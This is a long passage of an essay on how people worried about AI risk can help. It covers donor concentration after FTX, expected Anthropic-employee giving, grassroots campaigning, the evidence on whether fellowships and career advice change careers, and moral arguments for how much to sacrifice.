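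Levin's argument now applies best to people and projects that the large funders overlook or refuse. He recommended Epoch, which was then asking for small gifts to pay for short reports. Coefficient has since given Epoch more than double what it gave over the previous four years, so another $1,000 would probably do little beyond making Epoch slightly less dependent on one funder. More donors now give to political causes too, and rich donors have ways around the caps. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

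### FTX and the danger of one big donor

Sam Bankman-Fried, the most famous person to earn to give, went into finance to make money for charity and founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 its foundation launched the Future Fund, and by August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects. If it had kept up that pace for a year, it would have given the field more than Open Philanthropy did in 2023.

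FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. Nonprofits that had counted on its promised grants never received them. Many that had received grants since 11 August had to give them back as part of the bankruptcy, including money they might already have spent. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

The affair also exposed a weakness in earning to give when a donor sets no limit on it. A donor with $100 million might believe that every extra dollar does the same amount of good. If someone offers her a bet with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of losing it all, she accepts because the expected value is $102 million. For the same reason, she accepts again each time she wins. Over ten rounds, the expected value rises to about $122 million, but she has a 99.88% chance of ending with nothing and a 0.12% chance of ending with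 $102 billion.

Her first mistake is to value all dollars equally, because no field can do a thousand times as much good with $102 billion as with $100 million. She also ignores the charities that hired people because they were counting on her fortune. Bankman-Fried's case was worse because he gambled with his customers' money, which he had no right to do, however much good he calculated it would bring. An engineer who gives a fixed share of an honest salary and keeps some savings avoids these problems, but will never become a billionaire donor.

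In Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the director of an animal welfare charity says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. AI safety groups have had little chance to apply that lesson. Coefficient Giving has conceded that it provides "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and has asked other donors to contribute.

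### Should donors give before Anthropic's staff do?

Many of those other donors may come from Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would match what Coefficient expects to commit to the field in 2026. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate of a further $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matching gifts from the company.

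Hardly any of this money has reached a charity. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard, and the shares fell 13% on their second day of trading. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company's filing describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable. Some of the money will go to global health and animal welfare.

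Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives away half of his income, thought through the consequences a year earlier in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Suppose other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. He could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. Moving $100,000 from next year to this year would raise this year's budget by 9% and cut next year's by only 1%, so he should give it all now. He was even considering dipping into his savings. Coefficient makes a similar case. Hiring and planning take time, so an organisation that gets money today will be better able to use a flood of donations in two years.

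Kaufman warned that the company might fail, or that its staff might want to fund other things. But for someone who was going to give the money anyway, giving early is less risky than it seems. If the windfall never comes and other donors give $1 million again next year, giving the $100,000 then would raise the budget by 10%, barely more than the 9% it adds now. Giving early is a serious mistake only if other donations fall sharply. If they fell to $500,000, the charity would need the money more, and the $100,000 would raise its budget by 20%.

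Kaufman told Transformer that even if the AI industry crashed, nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares the way they did FTX's grants. But a crash would reduce the donors' fortunes together and shrink their future gifts. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna have since moved their stake into a nonprofit. A charity that replaces one big donor with a thousand Anthropic employees is less vulnerable to one donor changing their mind, but it is still vulnerable to a fall in Anthropic's share price.

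Giving early also makes less sense for a group that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to support. Transformer expects little of their money to reach organisations such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models, and money from AI companies carries an obvious conflict of interest. If the group's budget will be as tight next year as it is this year, Kaufman's reason for hurrying doesn't apply, and the donor would need another, such as a belief that little time is left to influence governments.

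### An appeal to millions

Rob Wiblin's *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) is for people who can't switch jobs. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests seven projects and tells readers to pick one and start this week.

Wiblin suggests talking candidly to friends, family and colleagues, because people decide which views are reasonable by listening to those they trust. He recommends explaining how one's own thinking has changed, and sending a video to anyone who is starting to worry. He also asks readers to post their opinions on social media. He believes that somebody is running networks of fake accounts to make the public look keener on an AI race than it is, and that journalists and officials who spend their days on these sites may be fooled. There are too few AI safety professionals to correct the impression. Finally, he wants people to write to, call and visit their elected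 representatives, since politicians take notice when a constituent makes an effort.

Wiblin's argument for the list is that politicians fear public opinion, and especially being blamed for a disaster after somebody warned them. If voters made AI risk one of their top concerns, he argues, the US government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, which come from a handful of factories and are housed in enormous buildings at known locations. China might then agree to a treaty out of self-interest. If it didn't, the United States could offer concessions, make threats or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects.

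The argument starts from polls. Wiblin writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast and want governments to prioritise careful development, even if America loses some of its lead over China. He links to a single Associated Press story for all three places and gives no percentages or question wording. The wording matters because most people will agree that almost anything should be developed carefully. Agreeing with a pollster also commits people to nothing. A politician needs to know how many people would change their vote over AI, and Wiblin concedes that the issue isn't yet extremely important to most people.

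Wiblin expects this to change because opinion on AI is flexible and moving fast. But it could also move back, for example if people come to like what AI does for them. The plan also needs voters to start caring, politicians to notice, and the laws they then pass to reduce the danger. Still, the first steps take little effort, and someone who spends an evening writing to a representative loses very little if Wiblin turns out to be wrong.

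The evidence that politicians will listen is better than the evidence that the public can make them act. Ishual's *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026) describes one man's work in Canada for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Since July 2025 he has briefed more than 135 lawmakers for at least half an hour each, and over 40 of them, nearly a tenth of the Canadian parliament, now publicly support the group's statement. But he was a full-time lobbyist and a former senior scientist in the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's group, so an ordinary constituent shouldn't expect the same reception. Signing a statement is also much easier than passing a law.

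### From a few recruits to the general public

Until recently, few people in AI safety would have written a list like Wiblin's. The writer robo complained in *robo's Shortform* (2024) that for a decade the community had tried to stop people building dangerous AI by doing more research on AI. Its members considered it gauche to ask governments to make such systems illegal. The community wasn't ready when the public turned out to be fairly receptive to regulation, and robo thought it still had no plan for when 40% of people shared its fears.

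They had put their effort into finding a few exceptional people. Aric Floyd attended a workshop on AI risk in 2022 and told Bergal that the organisers spent a "kind of absurd" amount on each guest. He took this as a sign that it was worthwhile for him in particular to think about the problem, and left feeling he should do something about it with his life. Floyd now presents videos for 80,000 Hours that anyone can watch.

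An expensive search for exceptional people makes sense in research, if a few of them do most of the good. A mass appeal makes more sense for getting people to write to a politician, because the hundredth letter counts for about as much as the first and writing one takes no talent for mathematics. A mass appeal also requires far less of each person, but its organisers lose control over what people hear and repeat, which revives Karnofsky's old worry about crude press coverage.

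PauseAI gives worried people something to do together. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 protesters joined its London rally on 21 November 2026 to demand a moratorium on the most advanced AI systems. Most were young, and they marched from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (CiudadCCS). For someone who is frightened and has no relevant skills, a march has advantages over a fellowship. Nobody turns her away, it takes an afternoon, and she meets other people with the same fear. She gets these benefits whether or not the government changes its policy, so her relief afterwards doesn't show what the march achieved.

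A thousand people is far fewer than the millions in Wiblin's title, and campaigners have looked for allies. In the United States, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on 20 October 2026, with partners that included Women's March, National Nurses United and the climate campaigners of the Sunrise Movement. KQED reported in *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) that activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters that month as part of a nationwide protest. In London on 5 December, hundreds marched behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to oppose the spread of data centres and call for controls on AI.

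Allies make a movement larger, but they want different things. A government could satisfy many of the people who object to data centres by moving the buildings or making them use less water, but the models inside would be just as dangerous. A ban on training more powerful models would please people who fear extinction, but it might do nothing for a nurse who fears that her hospital will replace her with a model that already exists.

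These groups are also short of money, according to Vael Gates's *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026). Gates thinks grassroots campaigning may be the most underfunded part of AI safety and that donations would be useful within weeks. Gates founded one of these groups, Humans in Control, and most of the organisations in the post wrote their own descriptions, so a donor should check their claims. But if Gates is right, the engineer's $20,000 would do much more good with these groups than at Epoch. She would first have to decide whether she wants to freeze AI, since someone can worry about AI without wanting to freeze it.

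## Does the advice change what people do?

Coefficient Giving has twice asked people who work on global catastrophic risks, or seem likely to, what shaped their careers. Asya Bergal published results from the 2023 round in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 respondents included staff of AI companies, people at technical and policy organisations, and promising newcomers. Coefficient asked them to list the four biggest influences on their current path, without giving them options to choose from. Even so, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing (11%).

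These shares are large for an open question, so it is hard to believe that the programmes have no effect, but they are probably too high. People who knew that a funder was asking may have thought first of the programmes it pays for. Coefficient also recruited its respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Bergal mentions both problems and says her team tries to correct for them. The answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022, so they are a poor guide to the programmes a newcomer meets today. Only six people named MATS and five named AI Safety Fundamentals, an online course run by BlueDot, probably because both had barely started.

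A bigger difficulty is that Coefficient surveyed only people who had joined the field or were close to joining. A fifth of them can owe a lot to 80,000 Hours even if hardly any of its readers change career. At the end of 2024 its newsletter had about 560,000 subscribers, according to 80,000 Hours (2025). If all of the thousand or so people then working full time on AI safety had subscribed, they would have made up about one subscriber in 500. Many of the others cared about different problems, and some will have changed jobs or given money without telling anyone. But Coefficient's survey doesn't measure how many people read the advice and did nothing, or lost interest in the idea after reading it.

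People can also use "influence" for effects of very different sizes. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that as a student he expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". In a call, an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him to gather information instead of waiting until he was sure, and introduced him to people doing the work. He still nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient, guesses that her friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Nanda could fairly list the call as a top-four influence, and Brewer could list her friends. But if the work can matter for only ten more years, a person who joins six months early adds a twentieth as much as a person who would otherwise never have joined.

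The effective altruism movement's own 2024 survey has the same weakness. According to 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents named the organization as important in getting them involved in the movement, more than named anything else. When asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, 34% named it, second only to personal connections. But these people joined a movement with many causes, and most joined before 80,000 Hours narrowed its advice to AGI.

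### Alumni, placements and adverts

Programmes usually report how many of their alumni now work in the field. In 2026 MATS put its total at more than 500 researchers. It says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active.

MATS gave a fuller account of its methods when it surveyed its first four intakes in 2024. Seventy-two people replied, and 78% of them were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing so independently, often without the security of a job. The response rate was 46%, so about 85 people did not reply. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. The true share is probably well inside that range, but 78% may be too high because people whose careers have gone well tend to be more willing to answer surveys about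 them.

It is harder to know what these people would have done without MATS. Among respondents, 78% thought that their published research "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise, but that figure doesn't separate hunches from fairly firm beliefs. Asked a separate question, 30% of alumni said they would have come without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, uses this answer to argue in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that people motivated enough to do the fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. MATS may be reporting its skill at choosing people as the effect of the programme. But a willingness to work unpaid might equally show how much the fellows valued their mentors, whom they could not easily have found elsewhere.

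Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that its main goal is to get strong people into the field faster, and that it deliberately picks those who look strongest. The survey results are more modest when judged by how much MATS sped people up. One respondent in ten said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. A few thought the programme had done them some harm. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer if they had stayed in their old job, and another came away feeling they had no place in the community.

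A later survey asked 123 alumni, a sample MATS calls heavily skewed towards successful ones, what the programme had done for them. Alumni mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times and a stronger CV 30 times, followed by professional connections and a reference from a mentor. Better skills make a researcher more useful wherever they end up, whereas a stronger CV mostly helps them beat other applicants, which benefits the field only if the employer makes a better choice as a result.

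For its *Half-year update*, covering late 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 new placements through its job board. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the best candidates had come from the board, although the number of weak applicants had also risen. Employers are a more reliable source on applicants' quality than grateful alumni. But some of the 181 people would have seen the same advert elsewhere, and the placements include fellowships and volunteer posts as well as jobs.

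The headhunters at 80,000 Hours, who send employers lists of promising people, apply a stricter test and count a success only when an employer hires someone who had not applied and whom it was not already considering. They have run 491 searches since 2023, and 80,000 Hours knew of 24 placements that these had affected. It believes the jobs in the 15 most recent cases would probably have stayed unfilled otherwise. That goes further than the evidence, because the employers might have hired their next choice. 80,000 Hours added in August 2026 that roughly half the people who eventually got the jobs it ran searches for had never been in its database.

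The most persuasive result is a negative one from 80,000 Hours, which spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media adverts and sponsored YouTube videos. In 2025 its staff concluded that the adverts were not attracting enough of the people they most wanted to justify the spending, and cut the marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. They then put more effort into making their own videos. The first long one, about a scenario for AI in 2027, had 5.1 million views by September 2025, but the team had not yet decided how to measure success.

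### How many careers did BlueDot change?

In its case for field-building, 80,000 Hours says that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. It reasons that if the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot's staff of seven can take credit for nearly 100 careers.

If the course raised each person's chance of joining the field by ten percentage points, then one in ten of the alumni now in the field, or 100 of the 1,000, would not be there without it. Nobody has measured the real increase. An increase of two points would mean 20 careers, and 30 points would mean 300. The low figure would fit people who were already applying for jobs when they signed up, and BlueDot favours such applicants. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take it because they are already interested,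 "so you'll never know the counterfactual". The high figure would fit people who had not known that such jobs existed.

The figure of 1,000 is also uncertain. On the same page, 80,000 Hours estimates that the whole field had "over a thousand" full-time workers in 2025. Either nearly everyone in AI safety has taken a BlueDot course, or the two counts use different definitions of an AI safety job. BlueDot also advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but Thomas-Walters could not find a definition of an impactful role, the number of graduates or the method behind the figure.

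Even if the course did change someone's career, it may not have added a worker to the field, because a strong runner-up might otherwise have taken the job. If the runner-up goes to work for a bank instead, the field is no bigger than it would have been without the course. If the runner-up finds another AI safety job, they may displace someone else. This chain ends when someone fills a post that would have stayed empty or gives up on working in the field.

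| Rise in each person's chance of joining | Careers the course accounts for | Extra workers if half the jobs would have gone to someone just as good | Extra workers if nine in ten would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 points | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 points | 300 | 150 | 30 |

The last two columns understate the effect a little, because employers usually try to hire the better candidate. If the runner-up is 90% as good, hiring the better candidate still adds the equivalent of a tenth of a worker. In the middle row, where someone else would have filled nine in ten of the jobs, that raises the total from 10 workers to 19. 80,000 Hours thinks the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often much larger than this, and that some organisations struggle to hire anyone at all.

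Displacement weakens the argument for becoming a field-builder less than it seems to. BlueDot's seven staff would also have displaced people if they had taken research jobs, so the discount applies to both options. Even at two points, the comparison is between 20 careers and seven. A donor has more reason to worry, because she is choosing between another course and something else. If her money produces two extra workers where she expected a hundred, she may prefer to pay for a research post that nobody else will fund.

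### Too many junior researchers and too few managers

The right column of the table depends on the job. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows of all other kinds. 80,000 Hours reports that the think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship at the same time.

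MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found a reason for the imbalance. Junior researchers need supervision, and a senior researcher can supervise only a few before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations with the money to hire more juniors therefore still take only people who can work almost alone. They rely heavily on recommendations from trusted people who have worked with the candidate, which is one reason fellowships matter so much.

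AI tools are making this worse for beginners. Senior engineers notice when a model has written badly designed code, but juniors often accept it and build on it. The people MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. MATS describes its findings as impressions rather than a count, but they suggest that a programme that trains one more junior researcher belongs near the right of the table, and one that produces an experienced manager near the left. The field has trained mostly researchers, and *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* adds that employers then tend to prefer former researchers for the other jobs too.

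However, experienced professionals can still struggle to get hired in AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with professionals trying to move into the field after an average of 15 years in law, government, technology and other work. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Others found that employers didn't understand their credentials, or would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Seven of the 18 no longer felt able to keep trying. One graduate of a transition programme complained of "gates and keys and locks" that outsiders can't understand.

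Most of these professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, so people with a grievance were probably overrepresented. But employers also described heavy competition for jobs. One organisation had 670 applications for one special-projects post, and one hiring manager said that in each round at least 20 people looked ready to go further. Many other applications were useless. AI had written some of them, and a few candidates could not discuss the experience on their CVs. If each of the 670 applicants spent four hours on the form, they spent 2,680 hours in total, well over a year of full-time work.

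The field can therefore need people without needing another applicant like the engineer. If several research fellowships turn her down, she should look at what employers cannot find before applying to more of them. Any experience of managing people or running projects may help her more than another online course in machine learning. She also needs to decide in advance how many months to spend on the search, because many candidates never learn whether they lacked a skill or narrowly missed a place. She can take some consolation from the same calculation that reduces BlueDot's achievement, since the world loses very little when a job goes to someone about as good as she is.

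### What better evidence would look like

Thomas-Walters checked what 17 training programmes publish about their results, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR and Horizon. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on at most $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it. Kidd replied that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one, and that Coefficient had investigated MATS in detail without making the results public. A grantmaker may well have good private evidence, but applicants and smaller donors cannot check it.

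Her remedy is to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, and a researcher looks up the applicants near that line eighteen months later. If 80% of those just above it work in AI safety and 70% of those just below it do, the programme probably made most of the ten-point difference, because applicants who score 69 and 71 are very similar. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The programmes already hold the scores, and most of the outcomes are on LinkedIn, although past applicants may have to consent to this use of their data.

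The main obstacle is small samples. With 60 people on each side of the line, a measured gap of ten points could reflect a true effect anywhere from a loss of about five points to a gain of 25. With 600 on each side, the range narrows to a gain of between five and 15. Most programmes would therefore have to pool their data. 80,000 Hours might have enough on its own, since in 2024 it received 9,444 applications for advice and held 1,317 calls.

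One organiser of training camps objected that he runs each course mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, and a study of borderline cases would never measure what the course does for them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best three are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are fair. Her design would help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but it would not settle whether the programme should exist.

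A person who narrowly misses MATS may get into another fellowship, so comparing fellows with near misses could understate how much MATS helps relative to no fellowship. The comparison could also overstate the benefit. If a fellow and a near miss apply for the same job and the fellow gets it, this counts as a success for the programme even though the field has gained nobody. Thomas-Walters therefore also wants to ask employers who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. That takes one question at the time of hiring and would replace the guesses in the table above with data.

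A commenter suggested that MATS choose fellows by lottery from among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that results would take six to 18 months to appear when there may be only a few years left before AGI. Those are serious objections to a lottery, but a programme could still look up people it rejected two years ago. ML4Good, which runs the training camps, published its own impact assessment after reading the audit and said it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

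Even an excellent study of careers would not show whether those careers make AI safer. A researcher can spend years on a method that fails, and some critics believe that recruits mostly end up strengthening the AI companies. Kidd points out that nobody can directly observe a fall in existential risk in the near term, and that the obvious substitutes, such as papers and job titles, might be badly misleading. He suggests, among other things, having a panel of experts judge fellows' research. If the experts also judged work by applicants who narrowly missed admission, without knowing who had been admitted, they could at least tell whether a programme leads to better research. Someone could also check whether an AI company or a government ever used the research. But the experts would disagree about what counts as progress. Kidd's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard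 method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. AI safety researchers helped develop it, and the field is still divided over whether it has made the world safer.

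## What reasons are people given for acting?

People who worry about AI hear at least eight kinds of reason for acting. Suppose several fellowships have turned the engineer down. Whether she applies again, gives away more of her salary or goes back to her old life will depend partly on why she wanted to help. With some of these reasons she could stop now with a clear conscience, but with others she could never say that she had done enough.

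### A duty or an opportunity?

The best-known argument from duty is in the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. Singer argues that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy, and Singer thinks the same principle applies to helping the refugees. He argues that distance makes no difference. Nor does the number of other people who could help, since nobody would excuse a bystander for leaving the child in the water because other bystanders were doing the same.

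Singer prefers a stronger principle, under which a person may stop giving only when giving more would mean sacrificing something of comparable importance. She would keep giving until the next gift caused her family as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them nearly as poor as the refugees. She would also work full time to relieve suffering, though Singer accepts that exhaustion makes people less effective. He thinks people are obliged to give less when others have already given, because they only need to supply what is still missing. This matters in AI safety, where large donors already supply much of the money.

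Singer's pond example is persuasive because the danger is obvious and the rescue is certain to work. Singer says philosophers can take a position on famine because nobody disputes that the suffering exists or that people can relieve it. With AI, many people dispute both that the danger exists and that people can reduce it. A closer comparison would be a murky pond that may contain a child, with 1,500 people around it throwing ropes, some of which could push the child under. A passer-by would still have a reason to help, but it would be much harder to say how much of her life she was obliged to devote to it.

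In GiveWell's *Excited altruism* (2013), Karnofsky wrote that he and his co-founder had made "no sacrifice whatsoever" in leaving finance to start GiveWell, because the work was more interesting and the pay cut hardly affected how they lived. He compared his interest to other people's hobbies and religious commitments, and hoped that newcomers would feel excitement rather than guilt. That same month, GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013) defined the idea as doing as much good as possible "with each dollar and each hour". Taken literally, that definition leaves no hour free, but Karnofsky set a limit. He wants to hold nothing back while he is working on doing good, but he isn't willing to give up everything else he enjoys.

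Someone who acts out of excitement may stop when the excitement fades. A reader asked Karnofsky what he would do if he woke up bored by GiveWell and passionate about a soup kitchen, and he said he might well choose the soup kitchen. An appeal to excitement is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who finds AI safety dull. Another reader warned that denying that any sacrifice is involved can sound disingenuous to people who have plenty of ideas for spending their money.

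Someone who enjoys hard problems can stay excited despite poor odds, but someone who needs to see results will lose that excitement. One donor wrote that much of his enthusiasm came from a bednet charity's reports on where his money had gone. AI safety groups can't document a prevented extinction in the same way.

### Alarm for everyone, or for oneself

Other effective altruists describe the world as a permanent emergency and want their listeners to respond as seriously as they would to a fire. About 14,000 children die every day, mostly from preventable causes. Slaughterhouses kill about 80 billion land animals a year. AI companies are racing to build something that nobody knows how to make safe.

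Firefighters can rest once a fire is out, but the AI race may last for years and the other emergencies for much longer, so someone who treats them all like fires never gets to rest. Calling something an emergency also doesn't help her decide what to do when success is unlikely, because a fire brigade with one engine and ten burning houses still has to choose a house. The rationality teacher Anna Salamon has proposed tests for what an emergency should change in a person's life.

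A simpler appeal is to the listener's wish to stay alive. In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (x-risk is short for existential risk), Nanda told recruiters to drop the moral philosophy. He argued that at least a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in his lifetime is reason enough to act under most reasonable moral views. In the forum version, he added that he gives people alive today much more weight than those in the distant future, and that this makes almost no difference to what he does.

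People who fear for their own lives have good reason to want somebody to solve the problem, but little reason to change career themselves. Suppose 1,500 people together cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point and the engineer contributes an equal share. She then lowers her own chance of dying by one in 150,000. If she values her life at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $67 to her. It might justify an evening spent writing to a politician, but a selfish person would do no more than that, because she gets nearly all the benefit of other people's work anyway. She would do even less if the field were less likely to succeed.

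Nanda's argument avoids this difficulty because he counts the danger to everyone alive. The danger to the reader herself gets her attention, but her concern for eight billion other people has to motivate her to act. Self-interest is more useful in politics, where a frightened voter can support a law that makes everybody share the cost.

### Keeping watch

By 2021 Karnofsky sounded much less excited. He had just argued, in a long series of essays, that this could be the most important century in history. He ended the series with *Call to Vigilance* instead of the usual call to action, because he often couldn't tell which actions would help and which would do harm. He felt "intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance", and thought the right response was to sit down and think.

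He therefore asked readers to take any action that looks good on almost every view of the future. Otherwise, he wanted them to learn about AI, meet other people who care about it and move their careers closer to the subject, so that they would be in a position to help when something important needed doing. He did not want them to "do something" quickly and then move on. The only thing he asked them to do immediately was fill in a form about their skills, so that people like him could find them later.

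A rejected applicant can do all of this. She always has to stay alert for opportunities, but she can do that while working another job and seeing her friends. Poor odds today don't count against this approach either, because a better opportunity may come along. The danger is that she spends the whole time preparing. When Karnofsky wrote, he gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. In May 2026 Qureshi reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. These forecasts are of different events, but anyone who planned to spend a couple of decades getting into position now needs a faster plan.

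### Whose job is it?

Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* introduced a far more demanding idea, heroic responsibility. The entry *Heroic responsibility* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, quotes the scene. Hermione thinks she has done her part to stop some bullying by telling a teacher. Harry answers that her job isn't finished until the other girls are permanently safe, and that even "trying your best isn't an excuse".

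A later explanation, also called *Heroic Responsibility*, applies this to a car dealership. The owner has hired an agency to run her adverts, but its departments keep passing a problem to one another. The agency is at fault, but she is the one losing sales, so she chases each department until the adverts run. In the comments, one reader gave the example of E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s, who noticed that ships were taking guns and manacles to the Congo and bringing back rubber. Nobody had asked him to investigate, but he did, and made it his mission to expose the abuses there.

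In Harry's version, a person may stop only when the problem is solved, and a small chance of success is no excuse. One reader of the later explanation observed that since nobody is going to solve most of the world's problems, all of them would seem to be his job. Others replied that people choose which problems to take on, and that responsibility includes recognising when to give up. Another reader said the idea had been "immensely toxic" to him when a friend threatened suicide and blamed him for not helping enough. He got out of the situation only by deciding that the responsibility wasn't his.

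With those amendments, heroic responsibility is good advice for a task someone has chosen. It means checking whether the job got done, not just whether you did your part. But it is a wrong way to assign blame, because if 1,500 people work on AI safety and each holds herself responsible for the entire outcome, together they count every death 1,500 times.

### What if the work will probably fail?

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The name was partly a joke, but his pessimism was real. As *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises it, he thought humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a workable plan for alignment, and that people should still do whatever most improved the odds. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that he put it that way because people who think they have no decent chance of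 reaching a goal often do nothing, even when one action clearly gives them a better chance than the others. "Dignity" replaces the goal of survival with one they can reach, making a serious attempt.

Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds counts as one unit of dignity. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% adds about one unit, and so does raising it from 0.001% to 0.002%, although with eight billion people alive, the first saves 80 million lives in expectation and the second saves 80,000. Anyone who knows the effects of two projects will rank them in the same order by dignity as by expected lives saved, because a higher chance of survival always means higher odds, but a tiny improvement no longer seems negligible when measured in dignity.

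This view allows people some rest. Yudkowsky said he had worked hardest when survival seemed about an even bet, because effort could then change the odds most, and that he was now trying a little less hard. He also thought that poor odds removed the excuse for lying or breaking other moral rules, since a scheme that relied on this would probably fail anyway. He warned against planning around a hopeful assumption, because people seldom stop at one. A plan that needs three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, has less than a 1% chance of working.

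The reply about "outs" accepts his premises for the sake of argument but calls his attitude "demotivating and depressing". In card games, an out is a card that would let a losing player win. A good player works out which cards those are and plays as though one were coming. This makes sense when the player knows the deck and will otherwise lose. In AI safety, nobody knows what is in the deck, and a desperate move could turn a fair chance of survival into a poor one. People differ in what keeps them going, so the engineer might reasonably use either attitude to motivate herself, but she should be more careful about using the card player's attitude to choose a project.

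Todd took a middle position in his interview with Qureshi. He finds pure excitement about AI "very off base", because even a good outcome could leave people in a world that feels alien. But he doesn't think dwelling on the fear helps. He advises people to admit that the situation is frightening, ask what they can do, and accept what they can't change. He is sometimes amazed and grateful to have any part in such an important moment, and he feels less stressed when he has worked out how he can help and is doing his best. Since nobody can guarantee success, he judges the work by whether it makes a good outcome more likely.

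This finally gives the engineer a part she could finish. But Todd doesn't say how much work it involves, and "doing my best" could mean one evening a month or seventy hours a week. Many effective altruists would try to calculate the right amount.

### Why the stakes can seem to allow no limit

If the same hypothetical field of 1,500 people together cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, they would save 80 million of the eight billion people alive, in expectation. That is an average of about 53,000 lives for each person in the field.

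Over a career of 80,000 hours, that is one life for every hour and a half the engineer works, so she could save more than one life in the time an evening at the cinema takes. Saving a child with bednets costs $5,500, which makes each hour of her work worth about $3,700. If she also counts a trillion people who might live in the future, her share rises to 6.7 million lives. Friendships and holidays look unimportant beside such numbers, and someone who takes them literally will feel guilty whenever she isn't working.

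But somebody had to choose every number in the calculation, and other choices give very different answers.

| Change to the example | Expected lives saved per person |
|---|---|
| No change | 53,000 |
| 3,000 people share the work | 27,000 |
| The field cuts the risk by only 0.1 points | 5,300 |
| A newcomer adds a tenth as much as the average worker | 5,300 |
| All three of these changes | 270 |
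| 80% chance of no effect, 12% chance that the risk falls by one point, 8% chance that it rises by one point | 2,100 |
| 80% chance of no effect, 8% chance that the risk falls by one point, 12% chance that it rises by one point | −2,100 |

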